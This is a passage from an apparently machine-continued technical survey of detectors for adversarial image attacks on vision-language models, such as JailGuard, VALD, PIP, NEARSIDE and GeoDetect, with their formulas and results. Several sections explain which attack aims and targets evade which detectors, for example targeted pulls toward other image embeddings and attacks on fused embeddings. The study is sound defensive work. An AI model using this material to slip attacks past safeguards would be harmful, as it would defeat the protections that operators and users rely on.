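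For images, JailGuard makes eight copies, altering each by a random rotation, a blur or a reduction in the number of colours. The model answers the user's question for each copy, and the detector converts each answer into a vector. Let Sᵢₖ be the cosine similarity between answers i and k. JailGuard divides each row of this table of similarities by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1, and then compares every pair of rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

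Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / Σₘ Sᵢₘ

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

JailGuard flags the input if any divergence Dᵢⱼ reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images. For example, if two of three answers are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.9 to both, the largest divergence is about 0.005 and the image passes. If the third answer's similarity is 0.5, the largest divergence is about 0.22 and JailGuard flags the image.

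JailGuard flags an input if even one answer differs from the rest, so making more copies increases both recall and false alarms. In a test on 200 image inputs, recall rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32, but accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies for most ways of altering the inputs. JailGuard also flags an input if the model refuses to answer for every copy, even though those answers agree.

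On MiniGPT-4, with 400 attacked and 600 ordinary inputs, JailGuard had a recall of 88.25% and a precision of 74.00%. It therefore flagged 353 attacked inputs and 124 ordinary ones, a false alarm rate of about 21%. The recall applies only to successful attacks, because Zhang and colleagues removed the failed ones from the test set.

Fares and colleagues adapted JailGuard for their own comparison, where its accuracy was 85% on LLaVA, 87% on OpenFlamingo and 85% on MiniGPT-4. The two versions of MirrorCheck reached only 66% and 67% on MiniGPT-4. JailGuard's higher score there is evidence that failed attacks alone don't explain MirrorCheck's low one. If only 37% of the attacks had affected the model's answers, JailGuard could not have reached 85% by comparing answers, unless the failed attacks also made the answers to the copies unstable. Captions that were partly wrong, in different ways for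 different copies, would fit both results.

### VALD: checking the embeddings first

Asking the model the same question many times is expensive, and most images are clean. VALD, which Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, introduced, first runs a cheap check that clears most of them. It makes ten mildly altered copies of each image, using large crops, masking of scattered pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The protected model's image encoder processes the original and the copies in one batch, and the detector averages the similarities:

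A(x) = (1/10) · Σₖ cos( E(x), E(Tₖ(x)) )

Here Tₖ(x) is the kth copy. If A(x) is at or above a threshold, VALD treats the image as clean and returns the model's normal answer. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images fall below it, which requires no knowledge of any attack.

Only images that fail this check go on to the second stage, where the model describes the original and all ten copies. VALD compares the 11 descriptions using JailGuard's method with a different text encoder, and clears the image if the descriptions agree. If they disagree, a separate language model, Gemma-3-27B, combines them into one description, keeping what most of them share.

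VALD's second stage can cancel a false alarm from the first, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage has cleared, so VALD's recall can be no higher than that of the embedding check. In practice, the second stage clears only another 0.5–1% of clean images.

Kadvil and colleagues tested three targeted attacks, MF-ii, MixAttack and M-Attack, on 1,000 COCO images. The main results use a perturbation budget of 16/255. MF-ii is the transfer version of AttackVLM. MixAttack also uses the image encoder's weights. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, does not need the target model's weights. The recall figures are for both stages together.

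| Model | Recall, MF-ii | Recall, MixAttack | Recall, M-Attack | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 7.0% |

These results are much better than MirrorCheck's, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. VALD was tested on larger perturbations, and two of the three attacks had access to the encoder's weights, so the embeddings probably moved further. Kadvil and colleagues attribute most of the missed attacks to images whose captions barely changed.

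The paper reports 100% precision for every attack, but this doesn't measure how well the detector works, because those rows contain no clean images that it could wrongly flag. In a separate test on LLaVA where 95% of the images were clean, precision under MF-ii was 56.8%.

The false alarm rate for Qwen3-VL is also above the intended 5%, even after the second stage has removed some alarms. Thresholds set on one collection of images can work less well on another. When Kadvil and colleagues used the COCO thresholds on Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs, VALD still caught nearly all the attacks but flagged more clean images. A false alarm in VALD mainly causes delay, because the user still gets an answer. An image takes 1.9 seconds if the first stage clears it and 22.9 seconds if it goes through every stage, compared with 1.8 seconds with no defence. The same errors would do more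 harm if an operator rejected flagged images, because users would then get no answer.

### What the embedding check can catch

An attack tunes its perturbation to the exact pixels of one image. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation that raises one pixel's value and lowers the next one's partly cancels out, while larger features, such as the outline of a dog, survive. The blurred copy's embedding then moves back towards that of the clean image, which widens the gap between the attacked image and its copy.

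As a rough model, suppose the attack moves the embedding by a distance d and a transformation preserves a fraction q of that movement. The attack then adds about (1 − q)·d to the usual distance between the embeddings of an image and its transformed copy. Because this distance does not depend on the wording of the answer, an attack that moves the embedding a long way but leaves the caption unchanged can still trigger the embedding check, whereas MirrorCheck should miss it.

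Under the same model, the detector can miss an attack in two ways. If d is small, as with an attack that transfers poorly, there is little to detect. If q is close to 1, the attack survives the transformation, and the original and the copy agree on the wrong content. M-Attack uses random crops while optimising the image, and cropping alone does not help against it. With ten cropped copies of each image, LLaVA's combined captions scored 0.359 for similarity to the human captions, compared with 0.360 with no defence. With blurred copies, they scored 0.707. These scores measure the repaired captions, not detection, but they show why VALD mixes several transformations.

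Vashagh and Razavi-Far provide separate evidence that stability under transformations is a useful signal. The cut-down detector's recall at a 5% false alarm rate rose from 74.10% to 88.25% when they added two measurements of how much weak transformations shift the image's embedding and its match to the text prompts. Recall rose only to 76.45% when they instead added two measurements of how far the image departs from typical clean images.

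The three signals should therefore fail in different places. The table gives predictions from the arguments above, not measured results.

| Situation | MirrorCheck | Answers to copies | Embeddings of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption becomes unrelated; attack breaks under transformation | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Caption changes to something similar | May miss | May miss | Flags if the embedding moved enough |
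| Caption unchanged; embedding moved | Misses | Usually misses | Flags |
| Caption unchanged; embedding barely moved | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Caption becomes unrelated; attack survives transformation | Flags | Misses | Misses |

The altered shipping bill probably belongs in the second row. An image generator would draw a printed form whether prompted for a shipping bill or a payment receipt, so MirrorCheck might well pass the image despite the invented bank details.

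When VALD's first stage, the embedding check, flags a failed attack, the second stage clears the image if the 11 descriptions agree. This suits an operator who only wants correct answers, but it lowers recall in a test that counts every altered image as an attack.

Asking more detailed questions could catch errors like the one on the shipping bill. *PDA* (2026) splits a caption into claims about the main subject, the number of subjects, the key object, the relation between them, and the scene. It then asks a vision-language model about each claim and corrects the caption where the answers conflict. But the model answering these questions also processes the altered image. If the attack has replaced the dog with a hydrant in the model's visual features, the answers may consistently describe a hydrant.

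### Ordinary errors that look like attacks

Vision-language models also make mistakes on clean images, and a consistency check cannot distinguish a mistake from an attack if both produce the same mismatch. In Fares and colleagues' results, the similarity scores of clean and attacked images overlap widely. For BLIP-2 with one of the encoders, clean images averaged 0.712 and attacked images averaged 0.439, but the lowest score for a clean image was 0.151 and the highest for an attacked image was 0.827. No threshold could classify both of those images correctly.

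A vague caption can cause low similarity. If the model writes "a street" for a photograph of a market, the generator has to fill in the rest, and the new image may look little like the original. The generator can also make mistakes when the caption is right, such as drawing the wrong number of people. Crowded scenes make both problems worse, because a short caption has to leave out most of the objects. Crowded scenes should also make comparisons of answers less reliable, since the model may mention the fruit stall for one copy and the cyclist for another.

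The user's question can also cause a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues found that a request to suggest names for a group chat gave very different answers each time, with no attack involved. Even a factual question can cause a false alarm if the detector makes enough copies. The model usually gave the same answer when asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, but an occasional differently worded reply produced a divergence of 0.11, well above the threshold of 0.02 for text. Both examples are text prompts, but an open-ended question about a picture should cause the same problem.

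A model can also make the same error on most altered copies of an image. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy image of two motorcycles for which the model reported three on most of the copies. It may have mistaken the edge of a car at the side of the picture for part of another motorcycle. The language model that combined the answers followed the majority, so the final description also gave three. Agreement between answers shows only that the model's reading is stable, and that reading can be wrong whether or not someone has attacked the image.

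## Detectors that read the model's internal signals

VALD's embedding check needs ten altered copies of each image. Other detectors compare the model's internal numbers with their usual values, so they need fewer extra runs of the model, or none. They take these numbers from the language model's attention to the image, its last hidden state before the answer, or the image embedding.

### PIP: attention during an irrelevant question

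The vectors that enter the language model, from both the image and the text, are called tokens. Each layer computes attention weights, which set how much the next word draws on each token. PIP, the detector from Zhang and colleagues, records these weights while the model answers a question that has nothing to do with the user's request:

1. The model receives the image and a fixed question, "Is there a clock?"
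2. As the model produces the first word of its answer, PIP records the attention to each of the 32 image tokens in each of the 32 layers.
3. Every layer has 32 attention heads, which compute separate weights. PIP keeps only the largest, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers.
4. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total is too high.

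These sizes are for InstructBLIP with the language model Vicuna-7B. PIP doesn't use the answer, so it doesn't matter whether the picture contains a clock. Zhang and colleagues chose a yes/no question because attention varied less between images for these than for questions about numbers or other things. A regular pattern on clean images makes a disturbance easier to detect.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier, a support vector machine, on 5,000 clean COCO images and versions of the same images attacked with untargeted PGD on the language model's output at 8/255. The difference in attention is large enough that a decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90.2% of attacked images, although it also flagged 15% of clean ones.

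PIP's false alarm rate depends on where the photographs come from. The classifier trained on COCO flagged 1% of clean COCO images but 10% of clean ImageNet images. To reduce false alarms, Zhang and colleagues added two more questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", each with its own classifier. Requiring all three classifiers to agree lowered the false alarm rate on ImageNet to 5.7%, but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 90.3%. On COCO, they required only two of the three to agree because it had produced fewer false alarms. An operator who doesn't know what images users will send would have to choose one rule in advance.

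Each model needs its own PIP classifier, because the number of layers and the attention patterns vary between models. Recall was between 91.7% and 98.2% on six other models, all versions of BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP. PIP also needs a model that answers questions, so it cannot protect a standalone CLIP model. Its recall drops when the perturbation is much smaller than in training.

### NEARSIDE: projection onto one direction

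Researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. They obtain the vector by subtraction, for example by averaging the hidden states for prompts that encourage truthfulness and subtracting the average for prompts that discourage it. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of subtraction to build NEARSIDE, a detector for attacks meant to draw out harmful answers.

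Let E(x) be the hidden state of the last input token in the language model's last layer, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. Given n pairs of inputs, each with a clean and an attacked version of the same image, NEARSIDE computes the average shift D and scores a new input by its projection onto D:

D = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( E(attackedᵢ) − E(cleanᵢ) )

score(x) = E(x) · D / |D|

The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs, which puts it halfway between the clean average and the attacked average. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the average was (1, 1) for clean inputs and (4, 5) for attacked ones. Then D is (3, 4), with a length of 5. The two averages score 1.4 and 6.4, so the threshold is 3.9. An input with the hidden state (2, 3) scores 3.6, which is below the threshold, so it passes.

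NEARSIDE uses a halfway threshold, so it misses a typical input if an attack moves it less than half as far along D as the training attacks did. Movement at right angles to D doesn't change the score.

Huang and colleagues built a dataset called RADAR to train and test the detector. They attacked each image with 5,000 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 32/255. They kept a pair of clean and attacked images only if two automatic judges agreed that the model's answer was harmless for the clean image and harmful for the attacked one. For each model, RADAR has 500 training pairs and three test sets, which take their harmful requests or sentences from different collections. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

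| Test set | LLaVA: recall | LLaVA: false alarms | MiniGPT-4: recall | MiniGPT-4: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-rlhf | 78.2% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| D-corpus | 88.4% | 0.4% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| Harm-Data | 43.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |

The low recall for LLaVA on Harm-Data is mostly a threshold problem. Huang and colleagues report that a lower threshold would have raised recall to 87.6%, and their figures imply a false alarm rate of about 7%, but they found that threshold using the test set. A likely reason the original threshold was too high is that the user's text also affects E(x). Both inputs in a training pair contain the same text, so much of its effect cancels out in D, but it doesn't cancel out in the score of a single input. A different kind of request can therefore shift the scores of clean and attacked inputs together.

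NEARSIDE still did much better than JailGuard, whose accuracy on these test sets was 46–58%. JailGuard gives the model altered copies of each input and compares its answers. NEARSIDE is also much faster, taking 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA, because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reuse the direction from one model on another, after fitting a linear map between the two models' hidden states on clean inputs. Accuracy was 78–97% from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 and 64–75% from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA. Reusing a direction would let an operator protect a new model without attacking it first, but the accuracy on LLaVA seems too low for practical use.

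Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, apply a similar idea inside CLIP's image encoder. They average the shift over 1,000 images attacked at a budget of only 1/255, and keep only the part in directions that clean images hardly use. This should reduce how much an image's ordinary content affects the score. They use one fixed threshold for all 16 of their datasets.

They then edit the layer's weights so that movement in this direction produces a visible response in the layer's output. The responses to clean and attacked images overlap heavily before the edit and separate after it. But with the published settings, the edit adds eight times the projection onto the chosen direction, and multiplying a score by eight does not make the two groups easier to tell apart. The separation must come mainly from the choice of direction, so a detector could probably measure the projection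 without editing the model.

### GeoDetect: distance from clean embeddings

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, measure how far an embedding lies from clean ones, whichever direction it has moved in. The input is the embedding z of the image and a batch of clean reference embeddings, 128 of them for CLIP. The output is a score from one of four measures, two of which are:

k-NN(z) = (1/k) · Σⱼ |z − zⱼ|, summed over the k nearest clean embeddings

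Mahalanobis(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The first is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, with k set to 10. The second is the Mahalanobis distance, where μ is the mean of the clean embeddings and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. If clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 from the mean counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore most sensitive to movement in directions where clean images vary little.

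The third measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how similar the distances from z to its nearest clean embeddings are. A clean embedding usually has some neighbours much closer than others. From a point well outside the clean region, all the neighbours are about equally far away, which gives a high value. The estimate is about 1.4 if every neighbour but the farthest is at half the farthest distance, and about 9.5 if they are at nine-tenths of it. The fourth measure, kernel density, estimates how crowded the clean embeddings are around z, so a low value is suspicious.

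For three of the measures, GeoDetect compares the score with a threshold. For local intrinsic dimensionality, it computes a value at each of several layers and combines these values with logistic regression.

These measures should work because clean embeddings vary strongly in a few directions and very little in most others. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that this pattern was stronger in vision-language models than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. An attack can move an embedding in the directions where clean embeddings vary little, and in their tests on CLIP, attacked embeddings had more of their energy in those directions than clean ones.

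Nearest neighbours had the highest AUC (99.65%) on ImageNet against an attack on the image embedding of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder at 8/255, followed by local intrinsic dimensionality (99.31%), density (98.72%) and Mahalanobis distance (96.62%). The ranking changes with the model and the part the attack targets, and attackers who know the detector can lower its AUC considerably.

### What GeoDetect's theorem covers

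Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theorem about these distances. Let M be the region where clean embeddings concentrate. The theorem assumes that a clean embedding z lies within a distance α of M, and that its attacked version z' lies at least γ away from M. If u is a random clean embedding, then

if γ > 3α, the expected value of |z' − u| is greater than the expected value of |z − u|.

Clean embeddings may lie up to a set distance from the clean region. If an attack pushes an embedding more than three times that distance from the region, it ends up farther, on average, from the embeddings of other clean images than it was before the attack.

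The theorem gives no guarantee for attacks that stay closer. Set α to 1, and consider attacks that leave the embedding at three different distances from M:

| Distance from M | Does the theorem apply? | Could a distance measure help? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes, since no clean embedding should lie this far out |
| 0.5 | No | Distance from M cannot identify it, since clean embeddings lie there too |

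A weak attack, with a small budget, few steps or poor transfer, usually moves the embedding less, so it is more likely to be in one of the last two rows. It may still succeed, since photographs of dogs and wolves both have embeddings in the clean region, and an attack could make the model describe a dog as a wolf without moving the embedding far outside that region.

The supporting argument doesn't show that attacks meet the theorem's condition. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues derive a lemma that attacked embeddings lie farther than α from the clean region, but the theorem requires a distance greater than 3α. Their measurements on CLIP show only that attacked embeddings tend to lie farther out.

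The condition is also not sufficient by itself. If the clean region is a line 100 units long, with clean embeddings spread evenly along it, a clean image at one end is on average 50 units from the others. An attack that moves this image to the middle of the line and 4 units to the side reduces the average distance to about 26, even though γ is more than 3α when α is 1. The theorem must therefore also rely on its other assumptions, which include Gaussian distributions and a clean region defined by a local batch.

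Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't imply any particular recall. It compares an attacked image with its clean original, which a detector never has. The detector has to compare the image with a single threshold set for all clean images, and an unusual clean photograph may lie farther out than an ordinary one that has been attacked.

There is some evidence that distance is a weaker signal for attacks that make small changes. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers other than CLIP, then examined the images with CLIP. CLIP's embeddings shifted even at small budgets, and shifted further as the budget grew. They then scored images by how far their embeddings were from the point towards which attacks tend to move them. AUC was 93.87% for a one-step attack at 8/255, but only 66.31% for CW and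 66.78% for DeepFool, two attacks that try to keep the change as small as possible. This score relies on the same kind of shift as GeoDetect's measures, though it is not one of them.

### The response profile: 70 prompts and 43 features

The detector from Vashagh and Razavi-Far describes an embedding by its similarity to a range of texts. It has 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt, and the detector summarises the 70 similarities, together with a few other measurements, in 43 features:

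| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics | 28 | Total positive similarity, mean, spread and maximum for each category |
| Concentration | 2 | Whether one category dominates |
| Prompt graph | 8 | Whether related prompts have similar scores |
| Distance from clean images | 2 | How unusual the scores are in the two strongest categories |
| Stability | 2 | How much small shifts, mild blur and contrast changes affect the embedding and the scores |
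| Embedding length | 1 | The length of the image embedding |

As the paper defines it, the last feature is the length of a vector already scaled to length 1, so it is the same for every image.

For the graph features, Vashagh and Razavi-Far link each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings. One of the features adds up the squared differences in score across all the links:

energy = Σ Aᵢⱼ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)², over each linked pair i, j

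Here sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j. An ordinary picture of a dog should have fairly similar scores for "dog" and "wolf". If an attack raises one score and not the other, the energy goes up. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, adding the graph features to the category and concentration features raised recall from 74.10% to 83.95% at a 5% false alarm rate. The full detector lost only 0.65 points of recall without the distance features and the embedding length. The distance features are the closest to GeoDetect's approach.

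Vashagh and Razavi-Far used clean and attacked images to train the network that turns these features into a score. In one setup, they trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on new images attacked the same way. In the other, they trained with PGD as the only attack and tested on the other four. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 0.03 on STL-10, except for CW, which has no fixed limit per pixel. The table gives average AUC over the three datasets and three CLIP-style encoders, with the lowest of the nine results in brackets.

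| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.9% (94.7%) | same |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% (94.7%) | 95.0% (92.4%) |
| AutoAttack | 98.4% (91.0%) | 96.8% (92.2%) |
| CW | 98.1% (91.7%) | 94.5% (90.4%) |
| Flow | 99.6% (99.2%) | 92.8% (90.1%) |

Across the four attacks other than PGD, average AUC falls from 98.5% when the detector is trained on the same attack it is tested on to 94.8% when it is trained only on PGD. Individual results range from 91.0% to 99.95% with same-attack training and from 90.1% to 99.8% with PGD-only training.

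The transfer to MI-FGSM and AutoAttack is not very surprising, because MI-FGSM is PGD with momentum and AutoAttack includes refined versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard AutoAttack with a simpler 20-step search. CW and Flow are better tests of transfer, because CW penalises the size of the change and Flow bends the image. Flow is the easiest of the five attacks to detect when the detector is trained on it and the hardest when the detector is trained only on PGD, so the detector probably learns some features specific to each attack.

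After training on PGD alone, the detector's average AUC is about the same as that of the cut-down version with only the simplest features, which missed about a quarter of attacked images. The paper gives no recall figures for the transfer test, and detectors with the same AUC can have different recall, but an operator shouldn't expect the full detector's recall on PGD to hold for an unfamiliar attack.

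Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a simpler detector that uses only the model's confidence in its top class. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had a higher AUC than the response profile in 6 of 15 comparisons, even when the response profile was trained on the same attack. On STL-10, its AUC was as low as 58%, while the response profile's stayed above 95%. The main advantage of the response profile's extra features therefore seems to be consistency across datasets.

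All of these attacks tried to make CLIP choose any wrong class, so the results show transfer between attack algorithms, not between aims.

### Training on attacks, and attacks that fail

The detectors depend on attacked images to different degrees, and they should also respond differently to an attack that leaves the answer unchanged. The last column below is a prediction based on how each detector works.

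| Detector | Attacked images in training | Could it flag an attack that leaves the answer unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | Needed to train the classifier | Yes, if attention to the image changes |
| NEARSIDE | Needed to find the direction and threshold | Only if the last hidden state still moves far enough along D |
| GeoDetect, local intrinsic dimensionality | Needed to train the logistic regression | Yes, if the embeddings at some layers become unusual |
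| GeoDetect, other measures | Used to set the threshold, but not essential | Yes, if the embedding moves away from clean ones |
| Response profile | Needed to train the network | Yes, if the similarities or their stability change |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set GeoDetect's thresholds on a mixture of clean and attacked images. An operator could instead choose the threshold that 5% of clean images exceed, as VALD does, which requires no attacked images. Krakover and colleagues reduce the need for attacked images further with a detector that compares each image with ten prompts, such as "An image with noise", and combines the similarities using statistics from 200 clean images. But they show that a prompt close in meaning to the others can separate clean and attacked images poorly, so choosing good prompts may still require some attacked images.

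GeoDetect's image scores and the response profile don't depend on what a language model writes, so an attack can alter them without changing the answer. PIP does use the language model, but with its own question. PIP's training set also includes failed attacks labelled as adversarial, so its classifier may learn to recognise some of them.

How NEARSIDE would treat failed attacks is harder to predict, because it reads the hidden state from which the model computes the first word of its answer. Failed attacks should pass undetected if D mainly represents the model's shift towards harmful behaviour, but NEARSIDE might flag them if D represents a general disturbance from the altered pixels. RADAR cannot separate these explanations, because Huang and colleagues removed every attack that did not produce a harmful answer. They report discarding quite a number of these images, and scoring them would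 show which explanation is closer to the truth.

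## Whether a detector holds when the attacker's aim changes

Most detectors have been tested against only one attack aim. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only untargeted attacks, as did Krakover and colleagues, while Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD only on targeted ones. Each detector had high recall, but may not against the other aim. There are geometric reasons to expect a difference, and a few experiments offer relevant evidence.

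### What the geometry predicts

An untargeted attack on the image encoder only has to move the embedding away from its starting point. Clean embeddings vary little in most directions, so many such moves take the embedding outside the region that clean embeddings occupy. A targeted attack may instead move the embedding towards that of another photograph, which is inside this region. If the attack reaches that embedding, a detector that measures distance from clean embeddings should miss it.

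For detectors that check the model's answer, the order should reverse, with untargeted attacks harder to catch than targeted ones. Targeted attacks usually aim for a description unrelated to the picture, while an untargeted attack can stop at an answer that is only slightly wrong, which is harder for MirrorCheck to catch.

The prediction for distance detectors depends on whether the attack's target is an image or a text. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues cite earlier work that found CLIP's image and text embeddings on two separate shells. An attack that pulls an image's embedding towards a text embedding therefore moves it out of the region of clean images, even when the text is ordinary.

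Detection also depends on how far the attack moves an image's embedding towards its target. Krakover and colleagues show that CLIP's image embeddings lie in a thin shell around their average. A rough model is a shell of radius 1 in which the embeddings of unrelated images are at right angles from the centre, so any two are about 1.41 apart. An attack that moves one embedding halfway to another in a straight line leaves it 0.71 from the centre and about 1.22 from all the other embeddings. No clean image lies there, but the attacked image is closer to the clean ones than they are to each other. A detector that flags only large distances from clean embeddings would therefore score the attacked image as less suspicious than a clean one.

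### GeoDetect: two points of attack on one model

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect on ALBEF, a model that has an image encoder, a text encoder and a third encoder that fuses their outputs. One attack altered the image to disturb its image embedding, and the other to disturb the fused embedding of image and text. Both had a budget of 8/255 and took 10 steps. The table gives the AUC of each GeoDetect measure.

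| Measure | ImageNet, image embedding | ImageNet, fused embedding | CIFAR-10, image embedding | CIFAR-10, fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 98.60% | 51.92% | 100% | 99.27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.94% | 81.41% | 100% | 100% |
| Density | 96.78% | 66.83% | 99.38% | 99.24% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 91.85% | 78.77% | 100% | 99.96% |

On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour measure goes from almost perfect to little better than guessing when only the part of the model that the attack aims at changes. Both attacks are untargeted, so this result doesn't compare targeted with untargeted attacks. But it does show that changing the attacker's objective can defeat a detector even if the budget and the number of steps stay the same.

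The first three measures in the table use only the output of the image encoder. An attack on the fused embedding need not move the image embedding far, because the later encoder can amplify small changes. The attack still seems to leave a trace in the image embedding, because the Mahalanobis distance, which can pick up shifts that are small in ordinary distance, reaches 81.41% using that embedding. Local intrinsic dimensionality also uses the fused encoder's output but does slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance, so using output from the part of the model under attack is not enough by itself.

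The results on CIFAR-10 are very different, and testing on it alone would suggest that the point of attack hardly matters. Its photographs are small and cover only ten classes, so their embeddings probably form tighter groups, which would make a shift of the same size stand out more. For the fused attack, nearest neighbours had AUCs between these extremes on STL-10 (75.95%) and Food-101 (86.46%).

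Some of the gap on ImageNet could also come from one attack failing more often than the other. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked every image in the test set, so the images they scored may include failed attacks.

On TCL, another model with a fused encoder, nearest neighbours detected attacks on the image embedding with an AUC of 96.10% on Flickr30k and 98.01% on COCO when the task was to match images with captions. For attacks on the fused embedding, the AUC was only 32.89% and 33.89%. An AUC this far below 50% means that attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean images were to theirs. This would happen if the attacks moved embeddings towards the inside of the shell, as in the rough model above, but there could be other causes.

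Reversing the rule, so that the detector flags small distances, would raise the AUC for the fused attack to about 67% but lower it for the other attack to 4% or less. An operator who doesn't know what attacks will target can't choose between the two rules. Local intrinsic dimensionality would be safer for TCL, since its AUC was 84–91% for both attacks on both datasets.

### PIP's recall and its odd false alarm rates

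PIP's recall also depends on what the attack targets. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, PIP caught 100% of images attacked through the image encoder and 96.5% of those attacked through the language model's output. The counts imply false alarm rates of 10% and 1%, respectively. If those rates were right, the comparison would be unfair, because a detector that flags ten times as many clean images should also catch more attacked ones.

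The false alarm rate of a fixed detector can't depend on the attack, so the mismatch between training and test attacks that Zhang and colleagues blame can't explain the gap between 1% and 10%. Chance doesn't explain it either. If the true rate were 5.5%, halfway between the two, 1,000 clean images would give about 55 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 7. The counts of 10 and 100 are each more than six standard deviations from 55.

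A copying error seems the most likely explanation. The published figures imply that this classifier raises false alarms on 1% of clean images in all the other COCO tests, whatever the attack, and on 10% in all the ImageNet tests. The results with the 10% rate appear in a COCO table, but they match the ImageNet results for the same attack to the last digit. If they come from ImageNet, the false alarm rate depends only on the photographs, as it should.

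The remaining results allow a fairer comparison, because the false alarm rate in each row below is the same for both attacks.

| Photographs | Rule | Recall, encoder attack | Recall, output attack | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Two of three questions raise an alarm | 100% | 96.8% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | One question | 100% | 93.8% | 10% |
| ImageNet | All three questions raise an alarm | 100% | 90.3% | 5.7% |

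The difference in recall of 3 to 10 percentage points is probably real. PIP has higher recall against the encoder attack, even though it was trained on the output attack. The encoder attack pushes the image features as far as possible from their original values. This probably disturbs attention more than the output attack does, because the output attack only has to change the answer.

GeoDetect and PIP both detect attacks aimed directly at the image encoder better than attacks aimed at a later part of the model. But both attacks used to test PIP were untargeted, so this pattern is only weak evidence about targeted attacks.

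### Anomaly detectors and targeted attacks

Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from PIP's developers, came closer to testing the geometric prediction. They ran targeted attacks on ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, three models that place images, text and audio in a shared embedding space. Every attack used a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. An attack succeeded if the model assigned the image to the target class, even when the class prompt was worded differently from the attacker's.

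They then applied standard anomaly detectors to the embeddings and counted the attacks that succeeded and escaped detection. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Attack | Target | Success rate | Undetected success rate | Share of successes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion Attack | Text | 93.18% | 20.04% | 78% |
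| MF-ii | Image | 37.26% | 28.66% | 23% |
| CrossFire | Image | 35.12% | 30.95% | 12% |

These results fit the prediction well. Images pulled towards a text landed far outside the clean region. On LanguageBind, they almost always ranked as the most anomalous among 100 reference points. Images pulled towards another image mostly went undetected. An attack designed to escape such detectors did better than all three, with an undetected success rate of 84.17%.

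The attacks' success rates differ greatly, which complicates the comparison. The last column partly corrects for this by including only successful attacks. But the image-aimed attacks may have succeeded mainly on pictures that already resembled the target, and such pictures would need only a small shift.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For Illusion Attack, the undetected success rate was only 0.42% with ImageBind on ImageNet, but 66.25% with One-PEACE on XmediaNet, the other dataset. A distance detector can therefore miss most attacks that aim at a text target.

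The researchers chose what share of images the detectors filtered based on the number of attacked images, which an operator would not know. The figures therefore don't show recall at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 5%. The table has no row for untargeted attacks because Zhang and colleagues used them only to compare how much they damage image search.

VALD caught 99.8% of MF-ii images on LLaVA, whereas the anomaly detectors caught only about a quarter of MF-ii's successful attacks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because VALD's test used different models and a budget twice as large. A gap is still expected, because VALD measures how stable an image's embedding is and can therefore flag an attacked image even if its embedding lies in the middle of the clean region. The geometric prediction applies only to embedding-based detectors that measure distance from clean images.

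### MirrorCheck on the two aims

MirrorCheck provides a rough test of the prediction for detectors that check the answer. Fares and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks on BLIP-2 and tried the randomised detector with 15 combinations of noise level and number of encoders.

| Attack on BLIP-2 | Aim | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, transfer | Targeted | 92.3% | 89.2–93.8% |
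| AttackVLM, query | Targeted | 96.4% | 90.3–99.0% |
| Attack-Bard | Untargeted | 89.8% | 79.0–95.2% |

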